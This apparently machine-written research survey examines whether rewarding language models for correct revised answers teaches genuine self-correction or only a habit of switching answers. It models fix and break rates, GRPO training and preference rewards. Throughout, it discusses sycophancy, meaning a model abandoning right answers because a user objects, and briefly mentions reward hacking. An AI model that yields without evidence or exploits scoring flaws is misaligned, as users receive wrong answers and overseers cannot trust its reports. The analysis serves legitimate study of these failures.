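# Whether rewarding a language model for revising its answers teaches it to correct or only to change

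## How a model revises an answer and how training rewards it

After a large language model answers a question, it may answer again if a user questions the answer or if it is instructed to check its work. The revised answer may repeat the first or replace it. Developers can train a model to correct its mistakes this way by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and adjusts the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. However, the score for a revised answer records only whether that answer is right, and a model can arrive at a right answer in several ways.

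*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) includes an exchange in which a model revises its answer. The model is given a number n that leaves remainder 2 when divided by 7, and must find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7. With n = 2, the product is 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, which is 27 × 7 + 3, so the correct answer is 3. The model reaches 192 but gives the remainder as 1. Suppose the user then asks "Are you sure?" (the paper's prompt is stronger, and warns that the solution might contain an error). The model works through the product again and answers 3. A program compares this answer with the stored solution, finds a match and awards one point.

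At least three processes could have earned that point. The model may have found its error, since on the second pass it reduced the 8 to 1 before multiplying, got 24, and so avoided the division that had gone wrong. Or it may have guessed again. Division by 7 has seven possible remainders, so a model that ruled out its first answer, 1, and picked at random among the other six would choose 3 one time in six. On a four-option question the chance is one in three, and on a yes-or-no question changing a wrong answer always makes it right. Or the model may have changed its answer because the user questioned it. People who ask "Are you sure?" often suspect a mistake, and a model that has learned this from human text may treat the question as a request for a different answer.

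These explanations imply different behavior when the first answer is right. A model that looks for errors should find none and keep its answer, while a model that guesses again or gives way will often change it. A model that guesses again would switch even after a neutral request to answer again, whereas one that gives way responds to the user's apparent wish. The wording of the reply doesn't reliably show which of the three happened, because an apology and a sentence such as "I see my mistake" can accompany any of them. A single revision may also mix them.

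### What reaches the model between the two answers

Sometimes a model is asked to revise its answer using only its own capabilities, without feedback from a person, another model or a tool. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, call this intrinsic self-correction. In their procedure, the model answers a question, reviews its answer and writes feedback on it, then answers again with that feedback in view.

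Why would a model that can produce the correct answer fail to do so the first time? Kumar and colleagues suggest that models often have the knowledge a problem requires but fail to use it. For instance, a model may be able to complete part of a proof when given the rest, but be unable to write the whole proof from scratch. Huang and colleagues are more sceptical. They argue that a well-designed prompt should already have produced the best available answer, so asking the model to review it adds no information and can bias the model towards a different answer.

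A user's doubt adds slightly more information. In *Are You Sure?*, Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues (2023) challenge models with messages that range from "Are you sure?" to "I don't think so, are you sure?" to a claim that the user's teacher called the answer wrong. None of them gives a reason. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) also distinguish a plain objection from one that names another answer. Naming another answer doesn't supply an argument either, but it gives the model a specific answer to switch to.

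*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new information, as an idealised reference for how a model should respond to doubt. Suppose, for illustration, that a model is 80 per cent confident in its answer, which is odds of 4 to 1 that it is right, and that users object three times as often to wrong answers as to right ones. After an objection, the odds should fall to 4 to 3, or about 57 per cent, so the model should be less confident but still keep its answer. Experimenters, however, commonly use a script that sends the same "Are you sure?" after every answer, right or wrong. That message carries no information about whether the answer is right, so the odds should stay at 4 to 1.

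An argument, a source or a measurement can shift the odds much further, so changing the answer is often correct. Warranted updating means changing an answer because the challenge contains good evidence or a sound argument. To decide whether a message contains either, *Pander Score* (2026) uses a second language model as a judge, with instructions to look for material that is novel, credible and meaningful. Arguments can also be wrong, so *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back* (Abbasloo and Cheng, 2026) treats knowing when to hold a position and when to yield as a separate capability from answering well. From here on, stubbornness means keeping a wrong answer when the challenge to it is right.

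### Four outcomes

The first and revised answers can each be right or wrong, which gives four outcomes. The table shows these outcomes and what each earns under a final-correctness reward, which depends only on whether the last answer is right.

| | Revised answer right | Revised answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **First answer right** | Right answer kept (reward 1) | Break (reward 0) |
| **First answer wrong** | Fix (reward 1) | Still wrong, with the same error or a new one (reward 0) |

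The fix rate is the share of wrong first answers that the model corrects, and the break rate is the share of right first answers that it replaces with wrong ones. Some authors, including Kumar and colleagues, instead divide both counts by the total number of questions, which gives smaller numbers. Readiness to change is how often the model changes its answer, whether or not the first answer was right.

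A model that finds errors should have a high fix rate and a low break rate, whereas one that has only become readier to change will tend to raise both. The useful measure is therefore discrimination, which is how much more often a model changes wrong answers than right ones. Yao and colleagues point out that a model changes an answer only when the influence of a suggestion outweighs how firmly the model held that answer. Two models can therefore change equally often for different reasons, one because suggestions influence it strongly and the other because it had little confidence in its answers.

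The final-correctness reward is the same down each column of the table because it does not depend on the first answer. Abbasloo and Cheng observe that it is the same even if the model discards a correct answer and later recovers it. What a model learns from this reward will depend partly on how many training questions fall in each row, because a model whose first answers are mostly wrong has few correct ones that it could change to wrong ones.

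### How a score changes the model

At every step a language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, determine those probabilities. Reinforcement learning needs no example of the ideal reply. It needs only replies that the model itself has produced, and a score for each. The basic method, known as the policy gradient, moves the parameters in proportion to

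(reward − baseline) × gradient of the log-probability of the output.

The gradient is the direction to move the parameters to make this particular output more likely. The term in brackets, called the advantage, measures how much better the output scored than a baseline. The update raises the probability of the output's tokens if the advantage is positive and lowers it if the advantage is negative. The update applies only to tokens the model wrote, so training does not make a user's "Are you sure?", which is part of the input, more or less likely.

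The baseline matters because a raw score is hard to interpret by itself. One point on a question that the model nearly always gets right is no sign that this output was better than usual. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a baseline that does not depend on the sampled output makes individual updates less noisy without changing the average update.

Older systems usually trained a second network to predict the expected score and used its prediction as the baseline. That network is often about as large as the model itself, which makes it costly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of outputs for the same question and compares them with one another. The advantage of output i is

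A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

If all eight runs in a group of the exchange about remainders begin with the wrong answer 1 and two of them end on 3, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each successful run then has an advantage of about 1.73, and each failed run has one of about −0.58. If one successful run recalculates the answer and the other switches blindly and happens to land on 3, both have the same advantage, so the update makes both the recalculation and the unexplained switch more likely. Blind switches that land on 5 or 6 are penalized, but a run that stays at 1 is penalized just as much.

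In its basic form, GRPO also gives every token of an output the same advantage. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as uniform credit to every step, whatever the step contributed to the result. The tokens that express doubt about the first answer, those that redo the sum and those that apologise all receive the same advantage of 1.73. If all eight runs score alike, every difference from the mean is zero, and *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) notes that the group then contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its outputs were wrong. The model learns from questions on which some runs succeed and others fail.

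Two devices limit how far training moves the model. Clipping removes the incentive to push a token's probability far from its previous value within one round of updates. A drift penalty limits change over the longer run. It subtracts from the objective a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of a fixed reference model, typically a copy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty is meant to limit reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting faults in the scoring. It applies whether the model gets better at finding errors or only becomes readier to switch answers, because both changes move it away from the reference model.

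Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, report that recent work has dropped the penalty on tasks with rule-based scoring, because it slows training and may not improve results. They warn that dropping it is riskier when a learned model supplies the score.

### Where the score comes from

In the exchange about remainders, the score came from an answer checker, a program that extracts the final answer and compares it with a stored solution. Such programs usually require a fixed format to separate the final answer from intermediate numbers, and developers often add a small reward for following it. Where correct answers can take many forms, as with proofs, another language model may compare them. Kumar and colleagues stress that the checker is available only during training. In use, the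 model must determine without it whether the first answer contained a mistake.

Most conversation has no stored solution. For these cases developers learn a reward from human preferences, a method that became well known through *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models. Annotators see two or more replies to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer. A separate network, the reward model or preference model, then learns to give each reply a number R such that the chosen replies tend to score higher. The usual assumption, which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, is that

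probability that people prefer reply a to reply b = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

If two replies have the same score, the reward model predicts that people will choose each one half the time, and if one scores a point higher, that they will choose it about 73 per cent of the time. The reward model can then score any number of new replies without further human work. Some developers replace part of the human labelling with judgements from another model.

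A checker's score depends only on whether the last answer is correct, so it does not reflect why the model changed its answer or anything else in the exchange. A preference model scores the whole reply in its context, so in principle it could favour a revision that identifies a real error over one that merely complies. But it is trained on annotators' choices. If annotators liked agreement, or could not tell that a confident retraction was mistaken, the preference model can reward the same kinds of reply during training.

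### Sycophancy

Giving way to users is usually called sycophancy. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, use the word for a model that "seeks human approval in unwanted ways", which covers both flattering feedback on a poem and retracting a fact. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) also defines it broadly, as affirming a user's beliefs, preferences or self-image at the expense of independent judgement. It excludes politeness, warmth and genuine agreement, and counts a shift in response to new evidence as appropriate. A narrower sense is enough for studying revised answers, so sycophancy here means moving to a user's position because the user holds or presses it, without adequate evidence.

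That definition depends mostly on the word "adequate", and there is no agreed way to measure adequacy. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* treats it as a matter of degree, since a sycophantic model moves further towards the user's belief than that belief justifies as evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) proposes a stricter test in two parts. The model's answers must stay the same whatever authority the user claims, and they must differ when the evidence in the context differs. The second part is needed to rule out a model that ignores every message, since it would pass the first.

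The test is clear enough to build a reward on, but its terms are debatable. It gives no weight to a claim of expertise, while Bayes' rule would give some weight to a source that is usually right. Its condition on evidence requires only that the answers differ, so a change in the wrong direction would satisfy it. It also counts a failure on either part as sycophancy, so a model that disregards good evidence is labelled sycophantic, as is one that flatters; this report calls disregarding good evidence stubbornness. Sharma and colleagues concede that how far a model should defer to a challenge is a nuanced question.

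Rewarding a model for its revised answers may strengthen its ability to find errors, in which case fixes should become more common without a matching rise in breaks. It may instead make the model more likely to change its answers in general, which also produces fixes and earns the same reward for them. Training against sycophancy carries the opposite risk, because a penalty on unjustified changes may also suppress warranted ones, so that the model keeps answers it should change. In both cases, it is difficult to make the reward depend on the grounds for a change, because the final answer is easier to score.

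## Why a reward for the right final answer can teach a habit of changing

If a model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, rewarding it for a correct final answer teaches it whichever habit, keeping or changing its first answer, earns more reward on the training questions. Which habit earns more depends largely on how often its first answers are right. The derivation below is this report's own and uses deliberately simple assumptions.

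### Keeping against changing

Let p be the chance that the first answer is right, and s the chance that changing a wrong answer lands on the right one. Assume that each question has a single right answer, so that changing a right answer always breaks it. A model that always keeps its first answer earns p points per question on average. A model that always changes earns nothing on the questions it first got right and s on the others, which averages (1 − p) × s. Changing therefore pays better when

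p < s / (1 + s).

If s is 0.5, the threshold is one third. On hard training questions, with p = 0.2, keeping earns 0.2 and changing earns 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so the reward favours changing every answer. On easier questions, with p = 0.6, keeping earns 0.6 and changing earns 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, so the reward favours keeping every answer. The same checker and training algorithm therefore teach opposite habits, depending on how hard the training questions are.

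The reward gives the model no incentive to settle between always changing its answer and never changing it. If the model changes its answer with probability q, its average reward is (1 − q)p + q(1 − p)s. This is linear in q with slope (1 − p)s − p, so training pushes q towards 1 if the slope is positive and towards 0 if it is negative. GRPO moves the exact threshold, because dividing by each group's standard deviation gives some questions more weight than others.

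Blindly changing answers can't earn more reward than keeping them once p exceeds one half, even if s is 1. On a question with k options, a model that rules out its first answer and guesses among the rest has s = 1/(k − 1), so changing earns more only when p is below 1/k, the accuracy of pure guessing. On other questions, a habit of changing earns more only if the model's replacements are better than random. This is easiest on hard open-ended problems, where first answers are rarely right but a second try sometimes succeeds. With p = 0.05 and s = 0.1, for example, changing earns nearly twice as much as keeping.

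The value of s varies between models. *Reflection or Re-Generation?* (2026) tested five models on four-option questions, telling them whether each first answer was right or wrong but not which option was correct. Models that knew an answer was wrong did not always find the right one, and how often they did varied. The gain in accuracy over ordinary self-reflection ranged from 1.1 points for DeepSeek-R1 to 7.4 for GPT-4o.

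The balance between p and s also matters when a trained model is in use. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (2026) notes that if a model is usually right the first time, a small break rate can cancel a much larger fix rate. At 90 per cent first-answer accuracy, a break rate of 5 per cent lowers accuracy by 4.5 points, and the model would need to fix 45 per cent of its wrong first answers to make up the loss. *Correction and Corruption* (2026) also describes revision using these two rates, and cites independent work by Liu and Meng that uses them to model repeated revision.

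*MatSciBench* (2025), a test of reasoning in materials science, shows the same pattern across difficulty levels. For five models that answer without an extended reasoning phase, self-correction worsened 342 answers in total and improved 233. Accuracy fell by 2.6 points on easy questions, 1.8 on medium ones and 1.1 on hard ones. According to the paper, the drop is larger on easy questions because more of the initial answers are already right, which leaves more to spoil and fewer errors to fix. For about 70 per cent of the answers that got worse, the model had criticized a sound answer for a fault it did not have.

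### When the model has some evidence of its own errors

Real models are seldom completely blind to their mistakes. Suppose that a model, after rechecking an answer, estimates the probability w that it is wrong. Keeping earns 1 − w and changing earns w × s, so the model should change only when

w > 1 / (1 + s).

With s = 0.5, changing earns more on average than keeping only if the model is more than two-thirds sure that its answer is wrong. At w = 0.6, keeping earns 0.4 and changing earns 0.3, so the reward favours keeping an answer that is more likely wrong than right. A user would probably want to know about the doubt, but a reward for the final answer gives no credit for expressing it.

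The estimate w depends on both the recheck's result and p, because a warning is weaker evidence of an error when most answers are right. For example, a check might report an error in 70 per cent of wrong answers and, falsely, in 20 per cent of right ones. The table uses these rates and s = 0.5 to calculate the average reward for three policies. The figures are illustrative, not measured.

| Share of first answers that are right (p) | Always keep | Always change | Change only if the check reports an error |
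|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.71 |

With this check, the reward favours using the evidence only when p is between about 0.16 and 0.64. Below that range, the model gets more reward by changing every answer, including those that passed the check. Above it, the model gets more reward by ignoring the warnings. A more accurate check widens the range. For example, if the check catches 90 per cent of errors and raises false alarms on 5 per cent of right answers, the limits move to about 0.05 and 0.90. A reward for the right final answer can therefore teach a model to revise selectively, but only if its first answers are a suitable mix of right and wrong. The weaker the check, the more balanced that mix must be.

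### Training on wrong answers alone

If every first answer in the revision data is wrong, p is zero and keeping the first answer never earns the reward. A model that corrects errors and a model that always changes its answer will then both change every time, so the reward cannot distinguish them. Training would even discourage a model from consulting an imperfect check, because the model loses points whenever the check misses an error, as the first row of the table shows.

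Such training can still be useful, because the reward favours a higher s, and a model that locates its error will usually find a better replacement than one that guesses. But the training gives the model no opportunity to learn when to leave an answer alone.

Developers have a practical reason to seek out failures anyway, because a model learns to correct slowly when it produces few corrections to reinforce. *Learning Self-Correction in Vision-Language Models via Rollout Augmentation* (2026), which concerns models that take images as well as text, reports that under standard reinforcement learning at most 0.3 per cent of sampled outputs contained a wrong answer that became right. Appending the word "Wait" to prompt a second look did not raise the figure above 0.3 per cent, and it stayed below 1 per cent with prompts that asked for self-correction.

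An experiment in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?* (2026) shows how one-sided corrections can go wrong even when each is accurate. The model had a false belief about a counting task with a limit, and training supplied correct answers only for cases where that belief gave the wrong result. Every correction therefore pushed the model to count the element equal to the limit as well. The model improved on the cases it had been getting wrong, but on control tasks it began to count too many elements. The overcounting grew along with the improvement (a correlation of 0.95 across 27 checkpoints, though these came from successive stages of the same few runs). In the runs where the false belief was strongest, most of the overcounting fitted a rule of including the next value above the limit. Training had selected outputs by their final answers, and this rule produced the right ones wherever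 the model was corrected.

That is a narrow task, and other replacement rules in the same study were less clearly tied to the training answers. But the experiment shows that corrections can be right in every training case and still teach a rule that fails in cases left out of training.

### What happened when right answers were added

Kumar and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2024, in supervised experiments that preceded their reinforcement learning method. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash answer competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset and then revise its solutions. They built two kinds of training data from these exchanges.

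The first method, adapted from STaR (Self-Taught Reasoner), kept only the exchanges in which a wrong answer became right, trained the model to imitate them, and repeated the cycle three times. The second, Pair-SFT, used supervised fine-tuning (training by imitation) on pairs that joined a wrong solution to a right solution of the same problem, so that each pair looked like a successful correction. The researchers then ran both methods again with extra examples in which the first and the revised answers were both right.

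Imitation involves no reward, but imitating only successful corrections has a similar effect to rewarding only fixes. The results below are shares of all problems.

| Training data | First answer right | Revised answer right | Fixes | Breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| STaR, successful corrections only | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| STaR with right-to-right examples | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
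| Pair-SFT, corrections only | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| Pair-SFT with right-to-right examples | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |

Training on successful corrections through STaR increased both fixes and breaks, as a greater readiness to change would. On the 500 test problems, the model made 4 more fixes and 19 more breaks. It fixed about 12 per cent of its wrong first answers, up from 10, and broke 35 per cent of its right ones, up from 30. The rise in fixes is too small to be strong evidence on its own. Adding right-to-right examples had a much larger effect. The break rate dropped to about 4 per cent, and the fix rate roughly halved, to between 5 and 6 per cent. On balance this was a large improvement over the base model, but revision now added only 0.4 points to the accuracy of the first answers.

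Pair-SFT fits the simple account less well. All its examples also turned a wrong answer into a right one, yet breaks fell from 15.8 to 3.6 per cent and fixes rose slightly. Training on data with no right first answers evidently can teach a model to always change its answer, but does not always do so. Kumar and colleagues compared the text of first and revised solutions and found that the fine-tuned models were conservative in their edits and often made none. They also found that, during training, the Pair-SFT model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its own. A model trained to imitate corrections may therefore fail to correct its new errors and instead repeat its answers.

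Adding right-to-right examples to Pair-SFT stopped the model from changing any right answers to wrong ones, but also from correcting any wrong answers. A model that never revised its answers would have had the same results in the table. Right-to-right examples therefore protect right answers, but imitation gives no control over how much they also prevent corrections.

Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts had the same result. When Kumar and colleagues rewarded only the second answer, the model soon stopped proposing different answers, and the gap between its first and second attempts did not grow. They explain that the model could do equally well on the training problems by improving its second attempt or by getting the first one right and repeating it. The threshold gives another reason. Gemini 1.5 Flash solved more than half of the test problems at its first attempt, and if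 its accuracy in training was similar, changing answers blindly could not have raised its average reward at any value of s.

### Reinforcement learning from failures

Several later methods avoid this drift towards keeping the first answer by asking for a revision only after a failure. In *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) trained a small mathematics model, Qwen 2.5 Math 1.5B, on 8,000 questions with up to five attempts at each. The exchange ended once the model answered correctly. After a wrong answer, if attempts remained, a simulated user told the model it was wrong and asked it to try alternatives. A right answer on any attempt earned the full reward.

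On five mathematics benchmarks, the trained model scored 45.6 per cent with one attempt and 52.5 per cent with two. A comparison model, trained to answer once, went from 42.3 to 43.2 per cent. Because second attempts followed only wrong answers, the trained model fixed about 13 per cent of its errors and the comparison model about 2 per cent, so the training made the model considerably better at using a second chance. Chung and colleagues contrast their design with that of Kumar and colleagues, in which the model is not told whether its first attempt succeeded and has a strong incentive to repeat it. In their own design, repeating the first answer earns no reward. In terms of the derivation, they moved p from above one half to zero.

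In *Reflect, Retry, Reward*, Bensal, Jamil and colleagues (2025) had models write a reflection between the two attempts. They first had each model answer every training query up to 64 times and kept only the queries on which it had failed. During training, they told the model that it had failed, asked it what went wrong, and had it try again. If the retry succeeded, they rewarded only the words of the reflection. One task was to choose and fill in the right function call for a user's request, and the other, Countdown, was to combine a few numbers into an equation with a given result.

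On Countdown, training raised Qwen-2.5-1.5B's accuracy from 6.0 to 34.9 per cent on the first try and from 10.2 to 45.0 per cent after a retry. On function calls, the trained Qwen-2-7B reached 77.3 per cent with a retry, slightly above the 76.6 per cent of an untrained model from the same family with ten times as many parameters. Much of the improvement appeared on the first try, before any reflection, which suggests that the models also became better at the tasks themselves. The fix rate, calculated from the same figures, rose from about 4 to 16 per cent for the Countdown model and from about 9 to 18 per cent for Qwen-2-7B.

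These numbers could not have shown whether the models would change right answers to wrong ones, because at test time, as in training, they retried only after a wrong answer. Bensal and colleagues describe the procedure as guaranteed to improve or maintain performance for that reason, but the guarantee depends on the external checker, which prevents a retry when the first answer is right. They also tested the trained models on four general benchmarks and found little loss, but the models answered each question only once, so the results don't show what they do when someone disputes a right answer.

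The paper adds that collecting only failures was purely for efficiency, and that learning from a stream of successes and failures would be equivalent. This is true within its method, which takes no action after a success. So even a mixed stream would produce no exchange in which the model should have kept its answer.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *ScRPO*, select failures more narrowly. They sample 12 answers to each mathematics problem and keep the problems that the model solves between 33 and 66 per cent of the time, because they consider problems of middling difficulty the most informative. The wrong answers go into an error pool. After every five rounds of ordinary training, the model receives answers from the pool, labelled as wrong, and has to analyse and correct them. So although the model can often solve these problems, every answer it revises is wrong and p is again zero.

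Average accuracy on five benchmarks was 64.8 per cent for a model of 1.5 billion parameters and 77.8 per cent for one of 7 billion, compared with 62.5 and 76.4 per cent after ordinary GRPO. Li and colleagues measure self-correction by accuracy on the error pool, which rose from 8.4 to a peak of 19.0 per cent for the smaller model and from 15.2 to 31.9 per cent for the larger. The pool contains only wrong answers, so this measure can't show how often the model changes a right answer to a wrong one. The model had solved each of these problems in at least a third of its original attempts, so even at its peak it was less accurate when revising a wrong solution than when starting afresh. Much of what the training taught may therefore have been how to abandon a wrong solution that was already written.

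An evaluation can have the same restriction, whatever the training data were. *Do LLMs Need Inherent Reasoning Before Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), a study of self-correction in Korean, tested its models on 100 wrong solutions from each of two mathematics sets. Because the test included no correct solutions, it could not penalize a model for rewriting every answer.

Training on failures alone is appropriate for some uses. If a program reports that a function call did not run, the first answer was certainly wrong, and the model should change it. But a user can send much the same message by mistake. These experiments do not show whether a model that learns to change its answer after reliable error reports will also do so after unreliable ones.

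### Putting right answers into the revision data

A developer can avoid the problem of p = 0 by asking the model to revise its right answers too. *Multi-Layer GRPO* (2025) does this most simply, by passing every first answer, right or wrong, to a second round of training. As the model becomes more accurate, p rises and the reward gradually shifts towards keeping answers. In Li and colleagues' comparison, this method averaged 61.5 and 75.8 per cent on the two models, below their own method. But those scores come from single attempts at fresh problems, so they do not measure which method makes a model better at deciding when to revise.

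Ren, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Failures*, directly control the mix of right and wrong solutions shown to the model. Their method, Correction-Oriented Policy Optimization (CIPO), combines ordinary GRPO with exercises that show the model a problem and one of its own earlier solutions. The prompt describes the solution's correctness as unknown, so the model cannot infer from the wording that it should change something. At the start, 30 per cent of the replayed solutions are right. If the model begins to change right solutions into wrong ones, an automatic rule raises that share, within limits of 20 and 80 per cent. The method also favours problems that the model solves in three to six of eight attempts.

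Alongside the mix, a penalty gives the model −1 instead of 0 when it turns a right solution into a wrong one. In the simple model above, a penalty of size λ lowers the average reward for always changing to (1 − p)s − λp, and the threshold becomes s / (1 + s + λ). With s = 0.5 and λ = 1, the threshold falls from one third to one fifth. CIPO's starting share of 0.3 lies between the two, so on these assumptions the penalty would turn a reward that slightly favours always changing into one that clearly favours keeping the solution.

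However, GRPO's normalization seems to cancel the penalty's direct effect. Each group in the second stream consists of eight revisions of the same earlier solution. Suppose that solution was right, and six revisions stay right while two go wrong. Without the penalty, the rewards are 1 and 0, and the advantages are about 0.58 and −1.73. With it, the rewards are 1 and −1, but the standard deviation doubles too, so the advantages stay the same. If the implementation follows the published equations, the penalty must work mainly through the rule that sets the mix. That rule compares the average score on right solutions with a target of 0.8. In this example the penalty lowers the average from 0.75 to 0.5, so the rule would replay more right solutions, which would raise p.

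However the penalty works, removing it lowered accuracy considerably. With the full method, Qwen3-4B averaged 64.4 per cent on six mathematics benchmarks, against 59.8 per cent for GRPO with the same batch size. Without the penalty, the average fell to 57.4 per cent, below GRPO alone. A fixed mix of half right and half wrong solutions gave 60.2 per cent. Ren and colleagues conclude that the penalty prevents over-correction and the loss of existing abilities. The result is consistent with that, but the model answered each problem only once, so the benchmarks measured general accuracy and not the break rate.

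CIPO also improved scores on tests of correction. On the mathematics part of CriticBench, a benchmark for criticizing and correcting solutions, CIPO raised the score from 67.6 to 75.4 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 70.7 per cent. On DebugBench, which asks for repairs to faulty programs, CIPO raised a separate coding model's score from 60.8 to 65.0 per cent, while GRPO raised it to 62.5 per cent. These results support the claim that CIPO improves correction, but Ren and colleagues do not report how often their model changes a right answer to a wrong one, which their choice of training data should have improved most.

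### Which answers users challenge

In conversation, p has to be the share of right answers among those that users challenge, which may differ a good deal from the model's overall accuracy. If a model is right 80 per cent of the time and users are three times as likely to challenge a wrong answer as a right one, the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule gives a share of 57 per cent. If they are ten times as likely, the share falls to 29 per cent.

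If s, the chance that changing a wrong answer makes it right, is 0.5, always changing earns more reward than always keeping only when fewer than one third of the challenged answers were right. For a model with 80 per cent accuracy, users would have to challenge wrong answers more than eight times as often as right ones. The ratio would have to exceed 18 at 90 per cent accuracy, but only 2 at 50 per cent. Users who name the right answer when they object raise s, which lowers the required ratio. If s were 1, the ratio would have to exceed only 4 for the model with 80 per cent accuracy.

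Users may be somewhat selective about when they object, since people who know a subject recognize some errors and even a beginner can complain when a program crashes. But a user with a mistaken belief will object precisely when the model is right, and someone who asks "Are you sure?" out of caution may ask it after any answer. The share of objections that follow wrong answers probably varies with the subject and the user's expertise, and the training studies discussed here do not measure it.

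Their designs nevertheless imply a value for it. The simulated user of Chung and colleagues never disputes a right answer, so the ratio is infinite, whereas a script that sends "Are you sure?" after every answer makes it 1. A model might learn from the first kind of user to change every challenged answer, and then meet people who challenge wrong answers three times as often as right ones. If 80 per cent of its first answers were right and s = 0.5, it would end up right on about 21 per cent of the challenged questions, compared with 57 per cent if it kept its first answers.

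## Measuring correction apart from readiness to change

A model's accuracy after revision depends on how many wrong answers it fixes, how many right ones it breaks, and how many of each it had to begin with. If p is again the share of first answers that are right, then

revised accuracy = p × (1 − break rate) + (1 − p) × fix rate.

The equation only counts answers, so it holds exactly for any set of questions with a score for both answers. Revision raises accuracy when fixes outnumber breaks, which means that

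fix rate > p / (1 − p) × break rate.

*Correction and Corruption* points out that the multiplier p / (1 − p) is 3 when 75 per cent of first answers are right and 19 when 95 per cent are. At 95 per cent, a model loses accuracy if it changes more than one in 19 of its right answers to wrong ones, even if it corrects every answer that was wrong at first.

Revision raises accuracy only while p, the share of answers that are right before revision, is below (fix rate) / (fix rate + break rate). For a model that fixes 20 per cent of its wrong answers and breaks 5 per cent of its right ones, the limit is 80 per cent. If the rates stay constant, repeated revision moves accuracy towards 80 per cent, whether it started below that level or above it. *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) follows the two rates over several rounds and shows that accuracy approaches 100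 per cent if the model never breaks a right answer. In *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024), the "Critique Score" is the fix rate, and the "Confidence Level" is the share of right answers that the model keeps, which is one minus the break rate.

### What the totals leave out

Two results from *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* show how little a change in accuracy reveals about the revisions behind it. Llama-3.1-8B, on the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, and Llama-3.1-70B, on the yes-or-no reading questions of BoolQ, both fixed 35.0 per cent of their wrong answers. The smaller model broke 19.1 per cent of its right answers and the larger one only 5.4 per cent, yet revision raised the smaller model's accuracy by 25.5 points and lowered the larger model's by 1.1. The smaller model started with 17 per cent of its answers right and the larger with 89 per cent, so the larger model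 had far more right answers to break and far fewer wrong ones to fix.

A reader also cannot recover the fix and break rates from accuracy before and after revision. Huang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 went from 191 right answers out of 200 to 183 when it revised its work on GSM8K. *Correction and Corruption* works out from these totals that GPT-4 made eight more breaks than fixes. Only nine first answers were wrong, so it may have made anywhere from no fixes and eight breaks to nine fixes and 17 breaks. Its fix rate could have been anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

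Counting only the right answers that a model abandons is no better, because a model that never changes an answer abandons none.

### Sensitivity and threshold

As an invented example, suppose a model gets 60 per cent of yes-or-no questions right at first. When challenged, it changes 50 per cent of its wrong answers and 30 per cent of its right ones. Two developers each train a copy to change fewer right answers, and both cut that rate from 30 to 15 per cent. Copy A does this by changing fewer answers of both kinds, and copy B by getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

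| | Before training | Copy A | Copy B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break rate | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Fix rate | 50% | 30% | 70% |
| Share of all answers changed | 38% | 21% | 37% |
| Revised accuracy | 62% | 63% | 79% |
| Odds ratio | 2.3 | 2.4 | 13.2 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 0.52 | 0.51 | 1.56 |
| Threshold (c) | 0.26 | 0.78 | 0.26 |

The odds ratio is one measure of discrimination. It compares the odds that the model changes a wrong answer with the odds that it changes a right one:

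odds ratio = [fix rate / (1 − fix rate)] ÷ [break rate / (1 − break rate)].

A ratio of 1 means the model changes right and wrong answers equally often. The ratio stays nearly the same for copy A and rises almost sixfold for copy B, although B changes nearly as many answers as the original model.

The last two rows come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to describe how people detect faint signals. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, apply it to models deciding whether to act, and it carries over if changing an answer counts as acting. The theory assumes that each answer gives the model some amount of evidence that it is wrong, and that the model changes the answer when this evidence passes a threshold. Wrong answers tend to produce more evidence than right ones, but the two bell-shaped distributions overlap. Then

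d′ = z(fix rate) − z(break rate)

c = −½ × [z(fix rate) + z(break rate)],

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so that z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. The sensitivity d′ is the distance between the centres of the two distributions, in standard deviations. The threshold c is measured from the point midway between the centres, and a positive value means that the model is reluctant to change. Copy A has only raised its threshold. Copy B has the original threshold and three times the sensitivity.

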